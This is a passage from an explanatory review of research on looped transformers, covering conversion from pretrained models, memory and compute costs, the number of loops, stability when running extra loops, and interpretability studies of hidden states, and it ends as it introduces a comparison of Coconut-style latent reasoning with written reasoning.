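Conversion requires much less training than starting from random weights. The researchers extrapolate that a randomly initialised model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with one built from Llama. However, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which describes a small Chinese model for tasks that involve using tools, compared both methods and found that looping from the start worked significantly better. It suggests that the model benefits from adapting to the reuse of its layers throughout training. So conversion saves training when a suitable model already exists, but a developer who plans to train a new one anyway has reason to build in the loop from the beginning.

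Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, added loops without any training. Simply running some middle layers twice usually made the model worse, because the later layers had learned to expect the hidden state after one application. Their remedy is to take several smaller steps. If *g* is the block and *K* the number of loops, each loop replaces the state *x* with

(1 − 1/*K*) × *x* + (1/*K*) × *g*(*x*).

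Suppose the state is a single number, 10, and the block would add 2 to it. The later layers are trained to take an input of about 12. If the block runs twice in full and adds, say, 1.6 the second time, the state ends at 13.6. With two half-steps, the state first moves to 11. The block would then add, say, 1.8, and half of that brings the state to 11.9.

The best variants of this method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a harder version of MMLU by 2.6 points, and two larger models' scores on other tests by a little over one point each. The choice of layers mattered. Looping four middle layers of a 28-layer model raised its average score by about half a point, but looping all 28 lowered it by 28 points. These loops compute the result of a single pass more accurately, but don't give the model further steps to reason with.

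### What 22 layers looped twice cost

Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its whole stack twice. To see what such a design saves, suppose 22 layers hold 3 billion parameters. Each parameter takes two bytes of memory and about two arithmetic operations per token, and each layer application stores 2,048 numbers per token in the KV cache, also at two bytes each. The table leaves out the vocabulary tables and the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text.

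| | 22 layers, once | 22 layers, looped twice | 44 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Operations per token | 6 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Memory for weights | 6 GB | 6 GB | 12 GB |
| Cache for 100,000 tokens | 9 GB | 18 GB | 18 GB |
| Weights and cache | 15 GB | 24 GB | 30 GB |

Looping halves the memory needed for weights compared with the 44-layer model, but it doesn't reduce computation or the size of the cache. The two loops produce different keys and values, and storing both sets doubles the cache compared with a single loop. With long texts, the cache can take more memory than the weights, so the saving matters less. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) ran into this problem on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The model ran out of memory on tasks with long inputs even after he fixed five software bugs.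 Processing the prompt in chunks let it handle texts 2.7 times as long.

Models can sometimes share one cache between loops. Ouro needs separate entries for all four loops when it reads the prompt, but it can keep only the last loop's entries when it generates text. This left its GSM8K score at 78.9% and lowered its MATH500 score from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only the first loop's entries cut the GSM8K score to 18.7%. Nanbeige's developers also tested a shared cache, but it consistently reduced the benefit of looping, so they kept separate entries for each loop.

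The 22 looped layers also don't perform as well as 44 distinct ones. According to *SMELT* (2026), Schwethelm and co-authors measured the difference by training ordinary and looped models with the same effective depth. They found that looping a block *r* times is worth about

*r*^0.46

distinct blocks, judged by how well the model predicts text. Two loops are worth 2^0.46 ≈ 1.38, so 22 layers looped twice do about as well as 30 distinct layers, at the cost of running 44. Four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks. If the rule held as far as 32 loops, it would credit Huginn's core with the value of about five blocks, compared with the 32 behind the "50 billion parameters" figure. But the measure is general text prediction, where looping helps less than it does with some kinds of reasoning.

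### Why developers settled on two loops

Nanbeige's developers chose two passes because further ones added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 92.7% on GSM8K, against 85.9% for its predecessor, which had no loops, but the newer model was also trained on more and better data. The developers don't report results for a version without loops trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much the second pass contributed.

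Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, isolated the number of loops more carefully. They trained four versions of a programming model with 7 billion parameters, each on 18 trillion tokens. The versions differed in the number of loops, and each ran as many in testing as in training. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects, they scored as follows:

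| Loops | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% |
| 3 | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.4% |

The collapse at three loops is partly due to LoopCoder's unusual design. To save time, it runs different loops for neighbouring tokens in parallel, so each position starts its second loop with the previous position's first-loop state instead of its own. The researchers found that this mismatch does about the same harm at each loop, while the benefit of another loop shrinks quickly. Ordinary loops don't have this mismatch, so the result doesn't show that a third loop is harmful in general.

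Gao and colleagues tried to answer their own objection about computation with Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model. Like MoEUT and many large models, Loopie is a mixture of experts, and it uses about 2 billion of its parameters for each token. They started from an ordinary 48-layer design with 30 billion parameters, halved the number of layers and ran each layer twice. This reduced the memory needed for training, so each processor could handle more text at once and work more efficiently. They used the time saved to make the model wider and slightly deeper, ending with 27 layers.

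Loopie overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and was still ahead at 800 billion. The researchers matched the two on training time, but by their formula Loopie does about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. The comparison therefore shows that a looped model can do better for the same training time on real hardware, but not that it makes better use of the same number of operations.

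Loopie also repeats its layers in a different order. It runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on, whereas Nanbeige and Ouro run the whole stack and then start again from layer 1. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes per-layer looping, as in Loopie, from full-stack looping and from versions that repeat only the middle of the network. The versions that repeat every layer have the same effective depth. But in per-layer looping, a result computed in layer 20 never goes back to layer 5, so it lacks the feature that made looping look like an alternative to written reasoning.

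*SMELT*, from another group that includes ByteDance researchers, makes the strictest comparison. It matches arithmetic per token, total parameters and KV cache at once. This is possible because the models are mixtures of experts, whose parameters and computation can vary separately. In one example, an ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, making 18 layer applications. To offset the extra applications, the researchers reduced the model's width to 1,056, then raised the number of experts to 288 to restore the lost parameters. The two models are within 4% of each other on all three measures.

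The researchers trained such pairs at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, and fitted a curve relating computation to prediction error for each design. They calculated how much less computation the looped design needed to reach the same error. With 10²⁰ operations it saved between 6.8% and 10.0%, depending on what fraction of the model was active, and with 10²¹ it saved between 14.7% and 18.0%. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the highest, 18.0%, runs from 8% to 28%.

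Schwethelm and co-authors had found that looped models perform worse than non-looped ones when computation is equal, but their looped models also had fewer parameters. When *SMELT* restored the missing parameters, the looped models did modestly better than the non-looped ones. Two loops also worked better than three or four, because adding loops required an even narrower model to keep computation equal. The differences between these versions were small, though, and the researchers trained each only once.

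Other results suggest that two loops aren't always best. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) offers a recipe for mixtures of experts with up to five loops. In models with 700 million parameters, the average score on seven tests rose from 39.0 with two loops to 39.5 with four, and a fifth loop added nothing. *Parcae* (2026) finds that, when the number of parameters is fixed, the number of loops and the amount of data should increase together as the training budget grows. A developer who needs a model to fit on a small device might therefore choose more loops than one who is free to add parameters.

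### Why running more loops than in training often fails

Unlike the maze networks, these models usually don't do better on hard problems when run with more loops than they were trained with. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports small models trained with exactly two loops, one of which had a prediction error of 2.92 with two loops, 3.02 with three, 3.14 with four and 3.43 with six. Performance falls more steeply in Ouro when it writes out its reasoning. On the 2024 AIME exam, the 2.6-billion-parameter version scored 70% with three loops, 65% with four and 39% with eight.

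Training with a fixed number of loops only rewards the state that the last loop produces. Nothing in it makes that state a good input for another loop, and the output layer has never had to interpret what comes after. Errors can also grow. Compare the block from the equilibrium example, *f*, with another that has the same fixed point, 6:

*f*(*z*) = 0.5*z* + 3 and *g*(*z*) = 1.2*z* − 1.2.

The first block halves the error at each loop, and the second multiplies it by 1.2. If the state starts at 6.1, the second block's error reaches about 0.2 after four loops, which may do no harm, and 3.8 after twenty.

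In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in small networks that added four-digit numbers. They found that the results depend a lot on where the network normalises its hidden state, that is, rescales it to a standard size. If the network normalises only the input to each layer, the hidden state keeps growing and eventually leaves the range the network can use. If it normalises the hidden state itself, the state stays within bounds but tends to settle somewhere that gives wrong answers. Adding a prelude and a coda made little difference. Training with random numbers of loops, as Huginn's developers did, helped considerably but didn't remove either problem.

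Their remedy, called STARS, combines random loop numbers with a penalty on the network's equivalent of the 0.5 and 1.2 in the example. A real hidden state has many dimensions, so the penalty applies to the largest factor by which repeated loops would magnify a small disturbance. Below 1, disturbances die out. On addition, the network then stayed at 100% however many loops it ran. The researchers also fine-tuned Ouro 1.4B with this method and measured its average over five mathematics tests:

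| Model | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| With STARS | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS made the decline smaller, but eight loops were still worse than four. *Parcae* takes a related approach, limiting how strongly the model can magnify what enters at each loop, which stops the hidden state from exploding in training. Its models match ordinary ones up to twice their size, but the benefit of extra loops at run time still levels off.

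*LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) offers more limited flexibility, letting the user choose any number of loops up to the maximum used in training. Each loop receives two numbers, which give how far along the computation is and how large a step to take. If the maximum is eight loops, a four-loop run takes steps twice as large as a full run does. During training, an extra loss term pulls the result of a short run towards that of the full one. With three layers looped eight times, the model had a perplexity of 10.3 on its test text, compared with 10.9 for a plain looped model and 9.5 for 24 distinct layers.

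Keeping a model stable over many loops is therefore easier than making it improve with them. Huginn can run a thousand loops without losing accuracy but gains almost nothing after the first few dozen. The converted TinyLlama did better with 32 loops than with one, although it was trained with an average of four. Even so, its developers say that building a model that can use more loops to solve harder problems than it saw in training is still an unsolved problem.

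### What the fall to two loops means for "thinking longer"

In the maze networks and Huginn, users could raise the number of loops to let the model compute for longer. In Nanbeige and Loopie, the number is part of the design, like the number of layers. The developers fixed it at two because that gave the most improvement for the memory or training time used. With the number fixed, these models fail the effort test, as ordinary transformers do. Gao and colleagues say that more loops may still be useful for studying reasoning, or where there is computation to spare at run time.

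Ouro is a partial exception because its gate can vary the number of loops between one and four. Current software handles variable loops poorly. When Ouro's developers tried to improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, the fast text-generation programs they used were built for models in which every token takes the same path through the network. The developers tried generating with four loops and then simulating early exits, and also training with four loops throughout. Neither approach improved the model, though they think it may have had little room left to improve.

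Fewer loops also mean fewer chances to send a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones. Within one forward pass, Huginn with 32 loops does this 31 times, Ouro three times, Nanbeige once and Loopie never. Written reasoning does it once for every token. Nanbeige, Loopie and a version of Ouro were also trained to write out their reasoning, so most of a long series of dependent steps still passes through text.

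## 2025 to 2026: what happens in the hidden state from loop to loop

A looped model might improve with more loops because each loop carries out the next step of a procedure, or because all the loops refine a single guess. Researchers can rarely tell which from accuracy alone, so from 2025 several groups examined the hidden states of models ranging from small networks trained on puzzles to Huginn and Ouro.

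### How researchers read and alter hidden states

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which sends an unfinished hidden state straight to the model's output layer as if it were the final one. Used after each loop, it shows the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. But a layer may store information in a form that the output layer can't decode, so a meaningless result doesn't prove that the information is missing.

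Probes like the one Yang, Lee and colleagues trained on their regression models can find information in other forms, such as which vertex of a graph the model has reached. Since a probe can pick up accidental patterns, researchers train a second probe on shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy from the first one's. If the accuracies are 0.90 and 0.06, the difference is 0.84.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by copying part of the hidden state from one run into another. Suppose the task in the first run is to find the vertex four steps from vertex 3, and in the second run, the vertex four steps from vertex 0. After two loops, we copy the state from the second run into the first. If the first run then ends with the second's answer, the remaining loops must be working from the copied state.

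Tools built for ordinary transformers can fail on looped ones. The Jacobian lens translates hidden states into words by measuring how small changes in a middle layer affect the output on average. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that the method fails at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and after about two loops in Huginn.

### Looking for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn

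Lu and colleagues gave Huginn 2,000 arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. When told to give only the answer and run for 16 loops, the model got 19% right. For their main test, they kept 67 problems that it had solved and in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should move up the list of predicted tokens first, and 7 later.

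The intermediate result and the answer moved up in rank together in the first few loops, with the answer generally ahead. In most examples, the intermediate result overtook the answer at around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

The readings also depended heavily on the layer and the method. Besides the logit lens, the researchers used a "coda lens", which runs Huginn's two coda layers before the output layer. After the fourth core layer, the coda lens gave digits, while the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". After the first core layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

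This is only weak evidence against hidden steps. The intermediate result could be present in a form that neither lens can detect, and Lu and colleagues used no probes or patching. A model may also not need separate steps for sums this small, since it can memorise many of them.

### Shrinking updates and repeated stages

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) measured how the hidden state moves without trying to translate it. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, they trained a 12-layer model with three groups of layers that loop separately (layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7). Within each group, the change made by each loop shrank quickly, usually within five to ten loops. The angle between successive changes settled at roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so the state followed a small spiral. Moving from one group to the next changed the state much more than a typical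 loop did. They conclude that loops make fine adjustments, while passing through different layers makes the larger changes.

They used this finding to design a stopping rule. Write Δₖ for the change made by loop *k*. The model stops when the length of

Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁

falls below a threshold twice in a row, which means that each loop is making nearly the same change as the last. Loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 milliseconds to 360 with hardly any loss in prediction quality. A rule based on the length of Δₖ alone lost quality when the researchers loosened it. The evidence comes from one small model, however, and averages over tokens could hide a few where the loops do something else.

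In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four larger models: Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, Parcae and a converted Llama. They ran each for 128 loops, mostly on GSM8K problems, and measured how far every layer's state was from its final value. Ouro kept drifting, but the other three settled quickly. Geiping and colleagues had seen the states of some tokens in Huginn circle or drift steadily, but Blayney and colleagues found that this is rare.

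The layers still change the state after it settles. Suppose the core has two layers, where the first computes 0.5*z* + 1 and the second adds 2. If the state enters a loop at 6, the first layer changes it to 4 and the second returns it to 6. The state has a different fixed point after each layer, and it repeats the same cycle in every loop. Blayney and colleagues prove that the attention patterns must settle too. In their measurements, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops.

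Ordinary transformers tend to work in stages. Some layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations that are useful for answering questions, and the last layers determine the next token. The looped models went through similar stages in every loop. Ouro's stages resembled those of the Llama models, even though it was trained from scratch. The converted Llama kept the stages of the original. In Ouro's later loops, the early layers moved the hidden state away from a predicted token, and the later layers moved it back. Huginn's mixing pattern did not match that of any known ordinary model, which the researchers attribute to the way it rescales the hidden state at every layer.

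In most of these models, each loop resembles the corresponding part of an ordinary forward pass, applied to the previous loop's output. Repetition can still help, as probes on Huginn's hidden states got better at answering science questions over about the first ten loops, then levelled off.

Blayney and colleagues tested whether settling protects a model that runs for more loops than it did in training. They trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, set how much of the state each loop carried over. They trained with at most 16 loops and tested with up to 128. At ρ = 0.25, the predictions stayed equally good and the stages kept their shape, but at ρ = 1 the state kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse. They say it remains unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

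### When each word is decided

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models: Huginn, Parcae, a converted OLMo, LoopUS (a converted Qwen model), and four versions of Ouro. It counts a token as decided at the first loop after which the model's top choice never changes. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were decided in the first loop. In LoopUS, 33% were decided after one loop and 96% after two. Huginn was the only model in which tokens were decided gradually, with 33% decided after one loop and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

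Later loops mostly strengthened a prediction the model had already made. In Ouro, Parcae and the converted OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top prediction had stopped changing.

These figures may understate how useful the later loops are. Most words in a solution are easy to predict from the words before them, but a few tokens that need many loops could determine whether the answer is right. The models had also written the answers using all their loops, so the first loop at each token was given text that later loops had helped produce.

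On prompt tokens, where the correct next token is known, Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62% over its loops. The version of Ouro 1.4B trained to write out its reasoning became less accurate, because its later loops made a correct first guess wrong at 9.1% of tokens and corrected a wrong first guess at 7.0%.

One measurement suggests that later loops use what earlier ones computed. Each prompt stated the answer to a question and then asked the question. In the first loop, no model gave the answer more attention than it would get if attention were spread evenly. Within two more loops, Ouro 1.4B increased its attention to the answer 16-fold, to about twice an even share. Huginn reached the same level more slowly, but Parcae and the converted OLMo never rose above an even share.

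Olszowiec and colleagues also tested how well the loops recover from damage by adding random noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt. Huginn, Parcae and the converted OLMo receive the prompt again at every loop, and noise 50 times as large as the state hardly affected them. Ouro and LoopUS receive the prompt only once, and noise four times as large as the state made them produce broken or unrelated text. This matches what Bansal and colleagues found with recall in maze networks.

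### One hop per loop, or several

It is hard to look for the algorithm a model uses on ordinary text, because nobody knows the right intermediate steps. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training small models to follow a path. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in jumbled order, and the model has to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. Each node leads to exactly one other, so the researchers know every intermediate step, but they never supplied these steps in training.

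A model that looped four layers eight times learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer model, with eight times as many parameters, failed in all five runs at the same learning rate but succeeded in four of five at a lower one.

On eight-hop questions, probes of the looped model could read a new node on the path about once per loop, a pattern the researchers call a staircase. The pace depended on the number of loops available. A two-layer core with 16 loops usually finished the path by the twelfth, while an eight-layer core with only four loops fitted several hops into one loop. In the ordinary 32-layer model, on four-hop questions, the nodes beyond the start were unreadable for the first 25 layers, and then all became readable within about five layers.

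Patching confirmed that the looped model used these states. Sesodia and colleagues copied in the state from a run on the same cycle with a different starting node. In two of three trained models, copying it after the second loop or later always produced the other run's answer, and in the third model this worked from the sixth loop onward. The later loops continued the path from the point the copied state had reached, which is strong evidence of serial dependence. These models also seem to have followed the path in order, at least when they had enough loops, rather than using the doubling method from Merrill and Sabharwal's proof.

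The staircase did not appear in every run. One 16-loop model reached the right answer even though the probes never found hops 2 to 7. The logit lens showed every hop in only one run for each number of loops tested, which may help explain why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn without probes. Huginn was also trained differently, with a random number of loops and on text that rarely has a single correct intermediate step. The models in this study had at most about 26 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large language models. But Sesodia and colleagues report that Zhang and co-authors found a similar pattern on another puzzle, where each loop handled a fixed number of positions, and that number depended on how many loops were available in training.

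A loop can do different things on different passes, even with the same weights. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained models with a two-layer core to follow eight-hop paths. The decoded prediction advanced mainly one node per loop in some cases and mainly two in others. In models with only six loops, it advanced at an irregular pace.

Wu and colleagues then tried to control how far the answer advanced in a loop. They added an extra loop and trained a small linear adjustment to the hidden state just before it, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The adjustment acted on each token separately, so it couldn't follow links in the graph by itself. With one adjustment, the extra loop advanced the answer by one node 99.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% without it. With another, it advanced the answer by two nodes 98.2% of the time.

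To see how this worked, the researchers copied attention weights between runs. Suppose C leads to D in one graph and to E in another. They copied the weights from a run that was reading C's link in the first graph into a run on the second, and the model answered E in 78% of cases. The copied weights had selected which link to read, but the link's destination came from the second graph. Exchanging weights between the one-node and two-node runs also switched the step size in most cases. After light fine-tuning, Ouro 2.6B behaved similarly on a task about people passing a letter to one another.

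Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, keep their roles from loop to loop. This is compatible with the previous result because a head that looks up the current node can keep that role while reading a different link each time.

The control weakened with repeated use. By the third extra loop, the one-node adjustment gave the right answer only 56% of the time. Control also depended on training. When Wu and colleagues trained models to advance exactly one node per loop, they could steer the models to take one-node steps every time but two-node steps only 13% of the time. The adjustments seem to select among operations that a model has already learned.

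### Combining stored facts over more steps

The graph puzzles put every link in the prompt. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied facts stored in a model's weights. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", an ordinary transformer has to retrieve John Lennon in an early layer and his spouse in a later one. If only the early layers store the second fact, the later ones can't retrieve it. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can look up the second fact wherever it is stored.

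The experiment used 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 invented facts linking them. In training, the models saw every fact, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question. The test questions required combining two of those facts. Four-layer and eight-layer models without loops failed completely. A four-layer core looped twice learned to answer the questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one looped four times needed about 2,000.

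Learning went through three phases. The model first memorised the training questions. After much more training, it could answer new questions about facts it had practised combining, and later still, it could combine facts it had never used together. Consistent with this, the logit lens showed the answer without the intermediate entity in the first phase, but showed the intermediate entity before the answer in the later phases. The eight-layer model also found the intermediate entity for unpractised facts but failed at the second step, as expected if its later layers had not stored those facts.

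Kohli and colleagues then trained models on longer chains, adding a step each time accuracy reached 95%. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 steps, or about two steps per loop. With extra loops at test time, it could handle up to 24 steps. When the researchers capped the training chains at 12 steps, extra loops let a model trained with six loops handle 14 steps and one trained with eight loops handle 19. Running longer let these models solve harder problems than they had seen in training, which Ouro and most other large looped models can't do.

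One model needed over 1.3 million training updates to master chains of four steps, then relatively few more to reach 19. Finding the rule seems to be the hard part, and the model can then apply it repeatedly.

Extra loops still helped only up to a point. At every chain length, the correct answer's lead over its closest rival grew and then shrank as the number of loops increased. Training with a varying number of loops slowed this decline. Supplying the input again at every loop, which had helped prevent overthinking in the maze networks, did not solve the problem.

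### Attractor models and what settling shows

If the hidden state usually settles anyway, a designer can build the model around the place where it settles. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, propose attractor models, which develop the deep equilibrium models of 2019. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output vector, *y*₀. A smaller network *T* then refines it until it reaches a fixed point *y*\*, where

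*y*\* = *T*(*y*\*, *y*₀).

As in the 2019 models, a numerical solver finds this point. The main difference is that the solver starts from a sensible prediction instead of zero.

An attractor model with 770 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.1, compared with 12.5 for Parcae and 13.1 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. A version adapted to puzzles, with 27 million parameters, solved 91% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 93% of a set of hard mazes after training on about 1,000 examples.

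After training, the language models' first proposal was already so close to the fixed point that one refinement step by the solver was enough, and skipping refinement altogether reduced performance only slightly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalisation. The loop had helped to train the rest of the model, which could then produce nearly the same answer without it.

This limits what we can conclude from settling. A state that approaches a fixed point may just be a single answer becoming more precise. Even when two answers are possible, the state can settle on one without any comparison. Consider the loop

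*f*(*z*) = 3*z*² − 2*z*³,

which leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", a state that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, and approaches yes. One that starts at 0.4 approaches no. The loop enlarges whatever lead one answer already has, much like the winner-takes-all mechanisms that Sloman calls proto-deliberative.

Settling doesn't rule out step-by-step reasoning either. In the models Wu and colleagues studied, the hidden state moved along a path for several loops and then stayed at the answer. A process that compares alternatives could also reach a fixed point after choosing one of those alternatives. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the hidden states represent before they settle.

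### Does halting follow difficulty?

A learned halting gate can determine both when the model stops and how much the prediction after each loop counts in training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) separated these two jobs. Its models used up to six loops to work out arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. Some had a learned gate like PonderNet's. Others had no gate and were trained with fixed weights on the predictions after each loop. The first prediction had a weight of 0.3, and each later one had 0.7 times the weight before it, except the last, which took the remainder. The models without a gate stopped when the gap between their two highest token scores was large enough.

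The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Gap between top two scores | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| With a simple gate | The gate | 2.8 | Not reached |
| With a larger gate | The gate | 3.6 | Not reached |

The gates tended to stop later on expressions with more operations, so they did respond to difficulty. But the hidden states available to them were worse. When Popescu and colleagues froze a model trained with fixed weights and added a new gate, the gate worked well. Adding a new gate to a model originally trained with one did not improve it. The problem was therefore mainly how joint training had shaped the states.

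They also tested Ouro's gate on six benchmarks at both model sizes, comparing it in each of the 12 cases with the best of several simple rules based on confidence or on how much the state was still changing. The simple rule was more accurate in five cases and used fewer loops in seven, mostly by small margins. Ouro's gate is therefore useful for saving computation, but it doesn't seem to detect anything that simpler measures miss.

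Huginn's rule stops the loops when the prediction changes little from one loop to the next. Kohli and colleagues found that this often stopped their models too early, because the prediction could stay almost the same while the probabilities were still spread over many tokens. They also required the probabilities to be concentrated on a few tokens. With both conditions, the number of loops rose with the number of steps in the chain.

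The match between loops and difficulty is much weaker in general language models. Olszowiec and colleagues compared five difficulty levels of competition mathematics problems. The number of times a model's top choice changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels. The one exception they report was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three. When they ran Ouro for six loops, its gate signalled a stop three to four loops after the top choice became final.

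This result doesn't necessarily count against the loops. A harder competition problem may need a longer written solution without making each token harder to produce, in which case the models would use more tokens rather than more loops per token.

### Sorting the evidence

| What the evidence supports | Findings | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Staircase confirmed by patching (Sesodia and colleagues); intermediate entity before the answer (Kohli and colleagues); steps selected by the entering state (Wu and colleagues) | Small models on artificial tasks, and a fine-tuned Ouro |
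| Effort set by the problem | More loops for longer chains or expressions (Kohli and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues) | Small models on artificial tasks |
| Alternatives held at once and compared | No direct evidence | |
| None of these | Shrinking updates (Pappone and colleagues), repeated stages (Blayney and colleagues), early decisions (Olszowiec and colleagues), settling (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad) | Mostly language models |

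The third row is empty partly because few of these experiments could have filled it. In the path-following puzzles, every node leads to exactly one other, so the model never has alternative branches to compare. Sesodia and colleagues found that nodes the model had already passed stayed readable for about two more loops. This short-lived memory of earlier results matters for revision, but those nodes are not rival options.

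Olszowiec and colleagues found that at 3% to 11% of prompt tokens in language models, an earlier loop predicted the right token but the last loop did not. A model can change its prediction this way without representing both tokens at once. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* comes closer to showing that models represent alternatives together, since it reports that looped models have a global workspace, a limited store whose contents many other processes can use. Such a store could hold alternatives for comparison, but its existence doesn't show that a model uses it that way.

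A direct test would need a puzzle with real branches, such as C–D and C–R in the graph from A to H. Probes would have to find both branches in the state at once, and patching one of them would have to change which branch the model pursued. Researchers have looked for several branches in continuous thoughts, the hidden states that Coconut feeds back as input, but that loop runs over tokens, not depth. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad used mazes, which do have branches, but reported only how many the model solved.

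## 2025 to 2026: silent loops compared with written reasoning

Ouro, Nanbeige and Loopie loop and also write out their reasoning. To test whether hidden computation can replace written reasoning, researchers have trained models to solve problems without writing any steps and compared them with models that write their steps out. The best-known attempt is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), from December 2024.

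### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, started with GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. After reading a question, their model uses the last layer's hidden state as the input at the next position, instead of picking a token. Hao and colleagues call this state a continuous thought. After a set number of thoughts, the model switches back to text and gives its answer.

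A looped transformer repeatedly updates the same positions, while Coconut adds a new position for each thought and runs the whole stack once for it. Coconut therefore repeats over tokens rather than depth, and earlier thoughts stay available in the KV cache. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so six thoughts lengthen the longest chain of layer applications before the answer from 12 to 84. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) calls looping over depth "vertical" and Coconut's approach "horizontal". It also describes "parallel" methods, which refine a set of thoughts together.

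Coconut learned its thoughts from written solutions, starting with complete ones. Over successive stages, thoughts replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps were left. At every stage, the model had to predict the remaining text. The thoughts therefore had to help predict later text, but they didn't have to encode the steps they replaced.

The main test of planning was ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed. Each puzzle gives statements such as "Alex is a grimpus" and "every grimpus is a rorpus", with many distracting branches. The model has to find a path of up to six steps through these statements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ProsQA and on GSM8K, the school math problems.

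| How GPT-2 was trained | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut, without the gradual replacement | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Gradual replacement by pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Gradual removal, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Hao and colleagues examined the model's silent thoughts by ending the silent phase early and making the model continue in words. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. After one thought, the most probable next step was "lempus", with a probability of only 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87, which the model could reach only through a different category, "grimpus". Across the test set, the probabilities were usually spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues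 interpret this as breadth-first search, in which the model follows several branches at once and drops the bad ones.

This would be close to Sloman's comparison of alternatives, but the evidence for it is weak. Any language model spreads its probability over several words when its prediction is uncertain. The researchers didn't remove one candidate from a thought to see whether the final choice changed. Proofs they cite show that a continuous thought can encode several paths at once, but not that this model's thoughts did.

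The results with pause tokens are a bigger problem for the claim. A pause token is a fixed placeholder that carries no result from one pass to the next. With the same gradual training, a model that used pause tokens did almost as well as Coconut on ProsQA, and so did a model with nothing in place of the missing steps. Nearly all of the gain on ProsQA therefore came from the training schedule. Hao and colleagues say that computing capacity may not have been the bottleneck there. On GSM8K, feeding back the hidden state scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, but written reasoning scored almost nine points higher still.

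### The gap above a billion parameters

Later methods tied the thoughts more closely to written solutions. CODI trains the model so that one of its hidden states resembles the corresponding state in a model that writes out its reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a second network during training, which has to recover each written step from a thought. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) compared these methods with written reasoning in GPT-2 and two Llama models, and also tested their own looped method, LOTUS. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

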